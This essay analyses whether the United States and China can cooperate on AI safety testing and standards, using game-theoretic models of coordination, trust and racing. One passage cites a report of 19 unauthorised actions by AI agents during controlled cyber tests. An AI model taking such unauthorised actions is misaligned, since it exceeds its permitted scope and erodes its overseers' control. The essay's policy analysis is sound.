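Events in 2026 suggest that Chinese testers will not get access to the leading American models soon. In April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with added safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable, but in mid-July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American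 users. MacCarthy and Schonander use the analyst Paul Triolo's phrase "politically radioactive" to describe giving Chinese institutions access to such models, and would keep the idea off the agenda.

None of this involved a joint safety test, but a government that blocks foreign customers from a model is unlikely to invite a rival's testers to examine it. Even companies in the same country can find mutual testing hard to arrange. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that earlier that year Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models.

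The two governments could still run a limited version of the biological test. They would agree on a protocol and a danger level. Each would then write its own questions, test its own country's models and tell the other whether any had crossed that level, without sharing its questions or methods. Each would have to trust the other's result unless it could download the model and test it itself.

### The case for refusing, and the reply

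The American security analysts Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue in *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024) that the danger comes from the partner, whatever the two sides exchange, and that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed". They expect China to offer cooperation on AI safety in return for looser limits on American technology, sign agreements that hold back American companies, break those agreements itself and then ask for more. On this view, even a harmless protocol can help China if the United States makes a concession to get it or is the only side to keep the agreement.

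De la Bruyère and Picarsic's main precedent is the AP1000, a nuclear reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. In 2006 China agreed to build its nuclear energy programme around it. Over the next decade, they say, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical designs and other data from the company. By 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

This is a good reason to be careful about giving a rival access to models and testing systems, where there is a lot to steal. It is weaker evidence against exchanging documents both sides choose to share, although regular contact could also give spies more opportunities. De la Bruyère and Picarsic also choose cases that went badly. Bucknall and colleagues describe one with more mixed results, the research laboratory Microsoft opened in China in 1998. Foreign ventures like this gave the Chinese technology industry a significant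 boost, as a critic would expect. But in 2015 a team at the laboratory also introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research everywhere.

RAND raises a different objection, which would apply even if China kept every promise. If safety research made Chinese AI more reliable, China might use it in more military and other critical systems, where it could still fail. RAND warns that better "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials once refused to share nuclear-weapon locks with Pakistan for a similar reason. RAND still recommends that the United States talk with China about risk management and incident reporting, where there are fewer technical secrets to lose.

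Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. A Chinese official with this worry might see a shared danger threshold as a future excuse to restrict Chinese models, even if the test revealed nothing.

The usual reply is that refusing to cooperate leaves both countries exposed to dangers that neither can keep out. Daniel Castro, of the Washington think tank ITIF, makes this argument in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. A model that made it easy to design a biological weapon would endanger everyone, wherever its developer was based. He therefore supports joint research, incident reporting and adversarial testing, without requiring the two countries to have the same laws.

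This reply is right about the danger, but the United States and China can each test their own models for it without working together. If they refuse all exchange, they lose the chance to learn from each other's methods and to find out what the other has tested. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks both matter. Technical research on the safety of the most advanced models is newer in China than in the United States, so Chinese testers may miss something that American testers know how to find. And if neither government knows what the other is doing, each will probably assume that its rival is ignoring safety.

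The more suspicious side can also benefit. Former American officials argue that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This supports American participation, but China could equally cite it as a reason to stay away.

Sheehan accepts that there is sometimes "a fine line" between testing for a capability and building it. His rule is to share methods that improve safety far more than capability. If a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Where technical exchanges are too risky, the two sides could discuss broader approaches to testing.

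A rough calculation illustrates his example. Suppose there is a 4% chance that Chinese models will cause a disaster that does the United States 1,000 units of harm. Making them 25% safer lowers the chance to 3%, which reduces the expected harm by 10 units. If the United States expects the extra Chinese capability to do it 4 units of harm, it should share the technique. A government that thinks worse of China's motives might expect 15 units of harm and refuse.

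But mistrust can also be a reason to share. If the same government thinks Chinese developers are careless and puts the chance of disaster at 8%, the technique saves 20 units, so sharing is worthwhile even if it loses the government 15 units. In practice, nobody can measure these quantities well enough to settle the argument. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but thinks that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up.

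## Does mistrust limit common standards in the same way?

Rival states can adopt the same standard without showing each other a model, a test question or a score, so most of the risks of joint testing don't arise. Standards that only require everyone to do something the same way can hold even between states that expect the worst of each other. Mistrust does matter when a standard requires a state to give up something valuable, or to report honestly when nobody can check.

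### Why some standards need no trust

Suppose states A and B both publish reports on their safety tests, each in its own format. A common format would let each easily compare the other's results with its own. Both would prefer any common format to none, but each would like it to be the one its own testers already know. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
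|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. If both states use A's format, B gets 2. B would get 3 if both used its own format, but 0 if it switched alone. A has no reason to switch either, so both using A's format is an equilibrium, and so is both using B's. Once the states have settled on a format, neither can gain by cheating. A can therefore expect B to keep to the format even if it doubts B's goodwill, as long as it believes B knows its own interests.

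The hard part is choosing a format. If the states choose without consulting each other, A should use its own format only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B will use it too. The game also has an equilibrium in which each state chooses at random, picking its own format 60% of the time. Their formats then differ 52% of the time, and each state gets only 1.2 on average. Either would do better by agreeing to the other's format and getting 2. Talks help, but they can drag on while each side waits for the other to give in.

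The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this argument about international communications in 1991. He used the idea of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Both common formats in the table lie on it. According to Krasner, governments disagreed over radio, telephones and satellites because they wanted different points on the frontier, and the result depended on their interests and relative power. They were not stuck in an outcome they all wanted to escape, as players in a prisoner's dilemma are. They created international rules for allocating radio frequencies, where no state could settle the matter alone, but none for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), where power was uneven and they disagreed on basic principles.

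A state has more bargaining power if it can do without a deal. If A's allies already use its format, failing to agree with B might still be worth 1 to A, but 0 to B. Waiting then hurts A less than B, so B is more likely to give in.

Mistrust of motives can still block a deal if a state expects its rival to use any gain against it. Suppose each state subtracts a fraction k of the other's payoff from its own. B's format is then worth 2 − 3k to A. If k is above two-thirds, that is less than the 0 A gets without a deal. But A would accept a neutral format that gave both states 2.5, because 2.5 − 2.5k is positive for any k below 1. Suspicious states should therefore find it easier to agree on a format that favours neither.

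### Standards that need trust or verification

A threshold for halting deployment is harder to keep to. Suppose two states agree to stop their companies from releasing any model that scores above a set level on a test of dangerous skills. Each state that complies makes both states safer by 2 units but loses 3 units of business. If both comply, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A complies, A gets −1 and B gets 2. If neither complies, both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each state gains by letting a release go ahead. If the lost business were worth less than 2 units, each state would comply for its own sake, whatever its rival did.

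The table compares such a threshold with two other standards that states have adopted or might adopt.

| Standard | What states would argue about | Reason to break it | Would a rival notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-reporting format | Whose format to use | Almost none | Yes, by reading the report |
| Incident definition, with a duty to report | What counts as an incident | Embarrassment or secrecy | Only if the incident affects others or becomes public |
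| Threshold for halting deployment | Which test to use and what score is too high | Lost business and influence | It would see a public release, but perhaps not the true score |

The reporting format comes closest to a pure coordination game. Any reader can see whether a report leaves out the margin of error or the number of attempts. But a report can follow the format and still contain false figures, so the format will not reassure a state that doubts its rival's results.

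A common definition of an incident is a mixed case. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that it would let countries connect their incident-monitoring systems. They add that governments would have to decide how serious an incident must be before they report it, and to whom. The choice of definition affects which countries look bad. Dong (2026) writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that in August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents during controlled cyber tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm. A definition that required harm would exclude all 19 actions, while one that covered any loss of control would include them. Under the broader definition, the countries that test hardest and publish what they find would report the most incidents.

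Once states have a definition, they have to decide whether to report honestly, which is sometimes in their own interest. If a state's AI system accidentally disrupted a rival's network, the state would have good reason to explain quickly, before the rival mistook the failure for an attack, although the rival might not believe the explanation. The state would have much less reason to report a failure inside one of its own laboratories, because the report might reveal a secret capability and the rival would probably never discover the failure.

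The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 could therefore work for some incidents even if trust stays low. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US also kept chip export controls out of its proposal that month. This makes it easier to agree on a definition without first settling the larger dispute. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which would require even less agreement.

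Thresholds so far depend mostly on promises by developers. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies publish their own frameworks for managing severe risks. Bucknall and colleagues report that a think tank under China's industry ministry has issued separate voluntary safety commitments, which several leading Chinese developers signed. A rival government has little reason to believe that a company will hold back a profitable model because of a voluntary promise. Even a binding threshold would be easy to evade if the developer's own country ran the tests and made too little effort to draw out the model's full capabilities.

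### What the allied network has agreed

In February 2026 the allied testing network published eight areas of agreement on how to evaluate AI, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should:

- state what they are testing for before they start
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
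- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- write headline findings that non-specialists can understand
- estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures.

None of this requires a government to stop a release or reveal a secret. A tester that ignores the advice mainly makes its own results less convincing. Chinese institutes could follow the same practices without joining the network or trusting its members.

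The members agreed that report templates are useful, but not on how flexible they should be, because evaluations vary so much. They also disagreed on whether every test needs a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. Mistrust is an unlikely explanation for these disagreements, since the members are allies and AISI gives technical reasons for them.

In July the network turned its general principles into detailed guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says this guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. The United States had been open about wanting influence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the February agreement reflects many of the American centre's efforts, and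 that the centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The coordination game predicts this. Even among friendly states, the member with the most expertise tries to make its own method the common one, and the others may accept it because they gain too. But the American description of the work gives the Chinese government a reason to see the practices as a gain for its rival, even though their content is mostly neutral.

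### Complaints about who writes the tests

Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sets out the Chinese complaint that American institutions write most of the standards for judging advanced models, and write them for products that American companies build. The most capable of these models are closed, so their developers do not publish the weights and can choose who gets access. Dong argues that access follows political alliances more closely than safety records, and that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" have become tools for protecting particular companies and making export controls look respectable.

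The complaint does not fit the allied network's own work well, since its pilot used an open-weight model and its guidance lets testers adapt their prompts. It is more convincing when applied to release thresholds. A company with a closed model can watch how customers use it, add safeguards later or withdraw it, but a company that has published its weights can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded. A standard that required developers to be able to halt deployment would therefore be much harder on Chinese companies, which publish many of their models. It might still be a good standard, since the inability to recall a dangerous model is a real risk, but Chinese officials are unlikely to regard it as neutral.

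Dong also describes the American complaint that an open promise to be safe offers little reassurance if no outsider can verify it. American critics who expect China to sign agreements and then break them have the same worry. The complaint applies to American companies too. Dong points out that when a developer declares a closed model safe for release, outsiders often can't tell whether anyone else took part in the assessment.

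Governments could address much of the Chinese complaint through bargaining, for example by letting Chinese testers help write the test or by choosing tasks that suit open and closed models equally. Bargaining would not address the American complaint, because a jointly written promise is no easier to check than one that China wrote alone.

### Do states capture standards bodies?

International standards bodies give rivals a place to bargain, but a state may try to capture them by gaining enough control to make their standards serve its interests at others' expense. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that a country that sets AI standards can strengthen its technological lead and its companies' position in foreign markets. They expect the spread of Chinese standards to make it easier for Chinese companies to export models and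 more expensive for American companies to compete.

Bucknall and colleagues give an example from telecommunications. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, so that governments can't favour local companies. In practice, they write, this has given Chinese actors cover to impose certain standards on foreign companies in China. Chinese actors had largely pushed those standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and stood to benefit from them.

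They nonetheless conclude that Chinese misuse of standard-setting is "more the exception than the rule" and that the most influential bodies still work well. They base this judgement on earlier research rather than a count of how often states have captured a standard, and it concerns older technologies with which the bodies had long experience. AI standards are newer, and states may have more to gain from capturing them. Still, the judgement counts against the idea that a rival's presence is enough to ruin a standards body. For instance, countries have worked through the International Organization for Standardization on security requirements for encryption equipment while keeping their own secure systems to themselves.

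Ordinary bargaining is also easy to mistake for capture. Chinese delegates who promote a standard that suits Chinese companies are doing what NIST openly says American testers do in the allied network. Capture would mean that the other members accepted a standard that left them worse off than no standard would.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which had 38 members by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that every nation needs "a seat at the table", according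 to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists aligning technical standards among its functions. Members try to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt a decision, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and as few as 14 could then adopt a standard.

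Observers disagree about whether standards will be an important part of the World AI Cooperation Organization's work. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) includes both views. Michael Caster, of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, thinks such institutions train officials and set technical standards, and so gradually shape what countries accept as best practice. Veronika Blablová, of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, sees the organization mainly as a way to group aid and projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks Chinese standards may spread less through documents than through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt.

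Download figures partly support Blablová's view. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, while Meta's Llama had 227 million downloads in 2026, according to The Next Web. A country that builds its public services on Chinese models may find it most convenient to use tests designed for those models, whatever WAICO decides. But downloads are only a rough measure of use and don't show which safety tests anyone runs.

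Many people in Washington saw the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. The State Department drafted a letter telling partner countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters story. The draft, which did not name China, said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not determine when or in what form the department would send it. The Chinese embassy replied that politicising technology would hold back AI everywhere.

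The coordination game shows how such a division could prevent a common standard. Suppose each rival's partners adopt its format, so that keeping separate formats is worth 2.5 to each rival instead of 0. Neither would then adopt the other's format, which is worth only 2 to it. The blocs would keep separate formats even if the rivals trusted each other completely.

The blocs still overlap. In October 2026 Kazakhstan was the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Kenya belongs to the allied testing network and also signed the Shanghai agreement. Testers in such countries have a reason to press both groups to accept the same kind of report, because it would save them work.

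## When is mistrust the obstacle, and when is it the temptation to cheat?

Two states that agree to run the same safety test can still run it badly on purpose. A state might make little effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, report a reassuring score and carry on as before. It may do so because it expects its partner to cheat too, in which case more trust would help. But it may also prefer to cheat an honest partner, and then more trust would make cheating more attractive.

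### The trust threshold

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to run a shared test faithfully or cheat by running it only in name. If both are faithful, each finds flaws in its own models, learns of flaws in the other's, and gets 4. A state that cheats a faithful partner gets 3. It avoids the cost and delay of honest testing and still receives the partner's findings, but its own models keep flaws that could hurt it. The faithful partner gets 0, because it has revealed its findings and delayed its own developers in return for a worthless report. If both cheat, each gets 2. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

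| | B tests faithfully | B tests only in name |
|---|---|---|
| A tests faithfully | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A tests only in name | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a trust dilemma. A does better by being faithful if B is faithful, and by cheating if B cheats. Let p be A's trust in B's conduct, the probability that B will test faithfully. Faithful testing is worth 4p to A on average, and cheating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). A should therefore test faithfully if

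4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3. This is A's trust threshold. If A is only 60% sure of B, it should cheat, even though it would rather both were honest.

Now suppose that a state gets 5 instead of 3 for cheating a faithful partner, perhaps because it can release a profitable model months before its rival. The condition becomes 4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Both states still prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating, but if they play only once, no level of trust in conduct makes honesty the better choice. Even if A were certain that B would be faithful, A would cheat, because cheating would give it 5 and honesty only 4.

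The states in the first game could make the test less exposing, for instance by testing a published model with public questions. A faithful state whose partner cheats would then get 1 instead of 0. A would compare 4p + (1 − p) with 3p + 2(1 − p), and the threshold would fall to 1/2. This is a good argument for starting with the less exposing forms of joint testing, but it does not work in the prisoner's dilemma, where A would still get more by cheating at every value of p.

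A general formula covers all these cases. Let F be what a state loses by being faithful to a cheat instead of cheating too, and let H be what it gains by being faithful to an honest partner instead of cheating. In the first game F is 2 − 0 = 2 and H is 4 − 3 = 1. As long as both are positive, the trust threshold is

F / (F + H).

The temptation to cheat is the obstacle if H is zero or less and mutual honesty is still better than mutual cheating. The change from one game to the other is gradual. For example, if cheating an honest partner were worth 3.9, H would be only 0.1, and a state would need to be 95% sure that its partner would be honest.

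Doubt about motives alone can keep two honest states below the threshold. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and so would always cheat. A can then be at most 60% sure that B will test honestly, which is below the threshold, so A will cheat. If B has the same doubt about A, B will cheat too.

### How a rivalry moves between the two games

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used these two games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain why states that want peace often arm against each other. In a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. His version of the trust dilemma is Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter leaves only if he fears that someone else will.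 In the prisoner's dilemma, Jervis writes, there are "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect".

In Jervis's account, a rivalry can shift from one game to another, because technology, geography and politics all change the payoffs. States are more likely to cooperate if they benefit more from mutual cooperation, if they suffer more from mutual hostility, or if each has less to gain by exploiting the other and less to lose by being exploited. In the testing game, raising the payoff for mutual honesty from 4 to 6 lowers the trust threshold from 67% to 40%. Lowering the payoff for mutual cheating from 2 to 1 instead lowers the threshold from 67% to 50%.

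He thinks the fear of being exploited matters most. A starving hunter will probably go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts the others, because one failed hunt would be fatal. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans disagreed about their own margin of safety when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

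The security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when states cannot tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones. A peaceful state then buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has a reason to strike first. AI seems to meet the second condition, since a model that finds software flaws can help to repair them or to exploit them. Experts disagree about whether AI favours attackers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report warnings that it could favour them by helping to invent biological weapons, but also note that it could improve cybersecurity.

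States do not always cooperate more when failure would be worse. In the version of the testing game where cheating an honest partner is worth 5, if mutual cheating were so dangerous that it was worth −1, a state that expects its partner to cheat should be faithful and accept 0. This is the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not give way. A government could do this by exploiting its rival's fear of an AI disaster.

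### The case for a trust dilemma

A description of a rivalry is seldom enough to show which game the rivals are playing. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model classified 604 entries as involving strategic choices by several parties, and matched each of these to about three games on average. The instructions encouraged it to include every plausible match, so that average partly reflects the method. But choosing between the games still requires defending particular payoffs.

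Most of the argument about the United States and China concerns a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The race matters for joint testing because a state might have to slow down if an honest test found a danger. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that this race is a trust dilemma, and that the assumptions behind calls for the United States to race are reasons not to.

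Their argument has four steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the technology must also be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
2. States know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. If so, racing threatens the survival of the racing state itself. A rival might attack its data centres to stop the project. Its developers might lose control of a system that could overpower any army, especially as a sudden leap would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's institutions.
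4. Each state therefore prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects its rival to.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without provoking an attack. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the state would have no rival to race against. The state might keep its project secret, which they think unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or the rival might expect to win, but that would require a close race with no time for safety.

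In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If the column player's payoff comes first in each cell of their table, a state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. F is then 1 and H is 8, so a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still be enough.

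The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. If a race is disastrous, mutual restraint is better than a mutual race, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. A trust dilemma also requires mutual restraint to be better than racing alone. A state that raced alone would have less reason to hurry and could spend more time on safety. It would still risk an attack, a loss of control and a coup at home, but someone who favours racing may think the prize is worth those risks. If the payoff from racing alone were 9.9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 11% to 91%, even though a mutual race would be just as bad.

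Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how high the threshold for trust can be. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned with survival would go ahead. By the same reasoning, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that China will hold back too. If it saw a 50% chance of losing control, it would need to be only 50% sure.

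### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a state's security is

its own AI capability − ψ × its rival's capability,

where ψ (psi) is a positive number that measures the strength of the rivalry. Making AI safer slows the growth of capability, so a state that takes more care always loses security. Each state therefore cuts safety to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues defend this way of measuring security by arguing that the danger of domination by a rival is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future.

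Their conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula leaves out any loss from misaligned AI. A state that places no value on avoiding a disaster has no reason to give up capability to avoid one. The formula also gives a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1. Suppose a careful state reaches a capability of 8, a careless one reaches 10, and ψ is 0.5. Two careful states get 8 − 4 = 4 each, and two careless ones get 10 − 5 = 5 each. Each state has a reason to be careless, and both do better when both are careless, a situation game theorists call Deadlock.

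A laboratory game can have the same feature. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players each earn 2 per round, and two safe players each earn 1. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. So playing unsafe leaves both worse off only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%.

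We can add the missing loss to Catalini and colleagues' formula. Suppose both states lose x on average if at least one of them is careless. With the same capabilities as before, the payoffs to one state are:

| Expected loss (x) | Both careful | Careless, rival careful | Careful, rival careless | Both careless | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | Deadlock | None |
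| 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Trust dilemma | 67% |
| 10 | 4 | −4 | −7 | −5 | Trust dilemma | 20% |

With x at 3, the payoffs are those of the testing game. To explain the pattern, let g be the capability that a state gains by being careless, here 2. A careful state always gives up g, but it prevents the expected loss x only if its rival is careful too. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, the state should be careful when p × x is at least g, so the trust threshold is g / x. If g is larger than x, the state should be careless however much it trusts its rival.

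The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the sizes of x and g. Catalini and colleagues in effect set x to zero, while Katzke and Futerman assume it is very large. The calculation also assumes that one careless state is as dangerous as two. If each careless state instead added a separate risk of x, a state could remove its own share whatever its rival did. It should then be careful whenever x was larger than g, whether or not it trusted its rival.

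### How likely is a loss of control?

The expected loss x is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. If the damage is 20 units on the table's scale, a 5% chance of disaster makes x equal to 1, and being careless is the better choice whatever the rival does. At a 15% chance, x is 3 and the trust threshold is 67%. At a 75% chance, the threshold falls to about 13%.

Estimates of the probability cover most of this range. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15% for a race to superintelligence. It reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that 38% to 51% of researchers in a survey of more than 2,700 saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses 75%, with 25% as a lower alternative, and describes the numbers as a scenario. These are judgements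 about a technology that nobody has built, so a government could reasonably choose a figure that puts it in either game.

Roussel and colleagues also consider how far ahead one state is. In their model, if both states fear a disaster enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it less, they may face a trust dilemma, or both may race. In another case, the leader pauses because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races to overtake it. Racing is most attractive when the two are nearly level, because being slightly less careful could then decide who wins. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited now, though improving.

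An honest joint test would remove only part of the danger, but states would also lose much less capability than if they gave up superintelligence. Suppose the test removed a fifth of a 15% risk, so that x was 0.6. If the delay meant losing 0.3 units of capability, the trust threshold would be 50%. If it meant losing 1 unit, the temptation to cheat would be the obstacle. Governments could therefore be in a trust dilemma over a quick test and in a prisoner's dilemma over one that might delay a major release for months.

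### How much does the winner gain?

The larger the winner's advantage, the larger g is. With x at 3, lowering g from 2 to 1 reduces the trust threshold from 67% to 33%, while at a g of 4 no amount of trust is enough. There are good reasons to doubt that the advantage would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

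These doubts weaken the case for racing, but they also weaken Katzke and Futerman's reply to it. Two of the main dangers they describe, an attack by a frightened rival and loss of control over an unstoppable system, depend on the advantage being decisive. A government might instead expect a large military and commercial lead without domination, which would give it a reason to race and less reason to fear the consequences. Their argument does not cover such a government. Katzke and Futerman say the dominant view in American politics favours a general technological lead over China, which is different from a race to superintelligence.

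At the other extreme, if the winner takes everything, a losing state is like the starving hunter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how fear might lead a state to rush out an unsafe system when it sees its rival about to deploy a powerful one, even if it would have preferred that neither deployed anything.

In Gan's model, even when an unrestrained race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, each country still has an incentive to advance in secret, although each would gain from mutual restraint. Gan therefore relies on monitoring to deter cheating. This result depends on the payoffs Gan assumes, as Katzke and Futerman's result depends on theirs.

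### What do leaders believe?

States act on the payoffs their leaders believe they face, even if those beliefs are wrong. President Trump has repeatedly said that the country leading in AI "wins", which suggests he thinks the winner's advantage is very large. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the Chinese government may be less tempted to cheat than many Americans assume, but this will help only if American leaders believe it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has pointed to a plan by the head of Alibaba to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence, though this is better evidence about one company than about the Chinese government.

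Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, which would raise x. They cite open letters by leading researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But leaders, not researchers or voters, decide whether a government tests honestly, and a leader could share these fears and still think falling behind would be worse.

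Public statements are also poor evidence of what leaders believe. Jervis notes that a state seeking cooperation should play down what it could gain by exploiting its rival, so a reassuring statement may be a tactic. A boast about winning may be aimed at voters but still gives the rival a reason to expect cheating. A Chinese official who takes Trump's boasts literally will conclude that the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever Trump privately thinks.

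Leaders can also misjudge which game they are in. Before the First World War, trenches and machine guns favoured defenders, but European governments believed that attackers had a great advantage, so each had reason to strike first. Jervis thinks they could have made themselves secure without threatening one another if they had understood that defence was stronger.

Officials sometimes leave out the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended that Britain build. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build one.

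## Does learning about a rival's progress make a race safer?

States that test AI systems together also learn how capable each other's systems are. This could make a race safer by correcting exaggerated fears of a rival's progress. It could also show two rivals that they are nearly level, which would give each a reason to cut corners on safety. Several mathematical models of such races give different results, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth and whether a state can still react to what it learns.

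### A race that the fastest team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the chance of disaster, because only the winner uses its AI.

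A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if capabilities range widely.

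Suppose the teams are two states, with μ = 2 and e = 1. State A has a capability of 1.4 and state B has 1.0. Armstrong and colleagues consider three conditions.

If neither state knows anyone's capability, even its own, each expects to win half the time. Giving up a small amount of safety, ε, raises a state's chance of winning by ε/2, and a win is worth s, which is at most 1. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. The expected gain, s × ε/2, is therefore never more than the expected loss, ε/2, so both states choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

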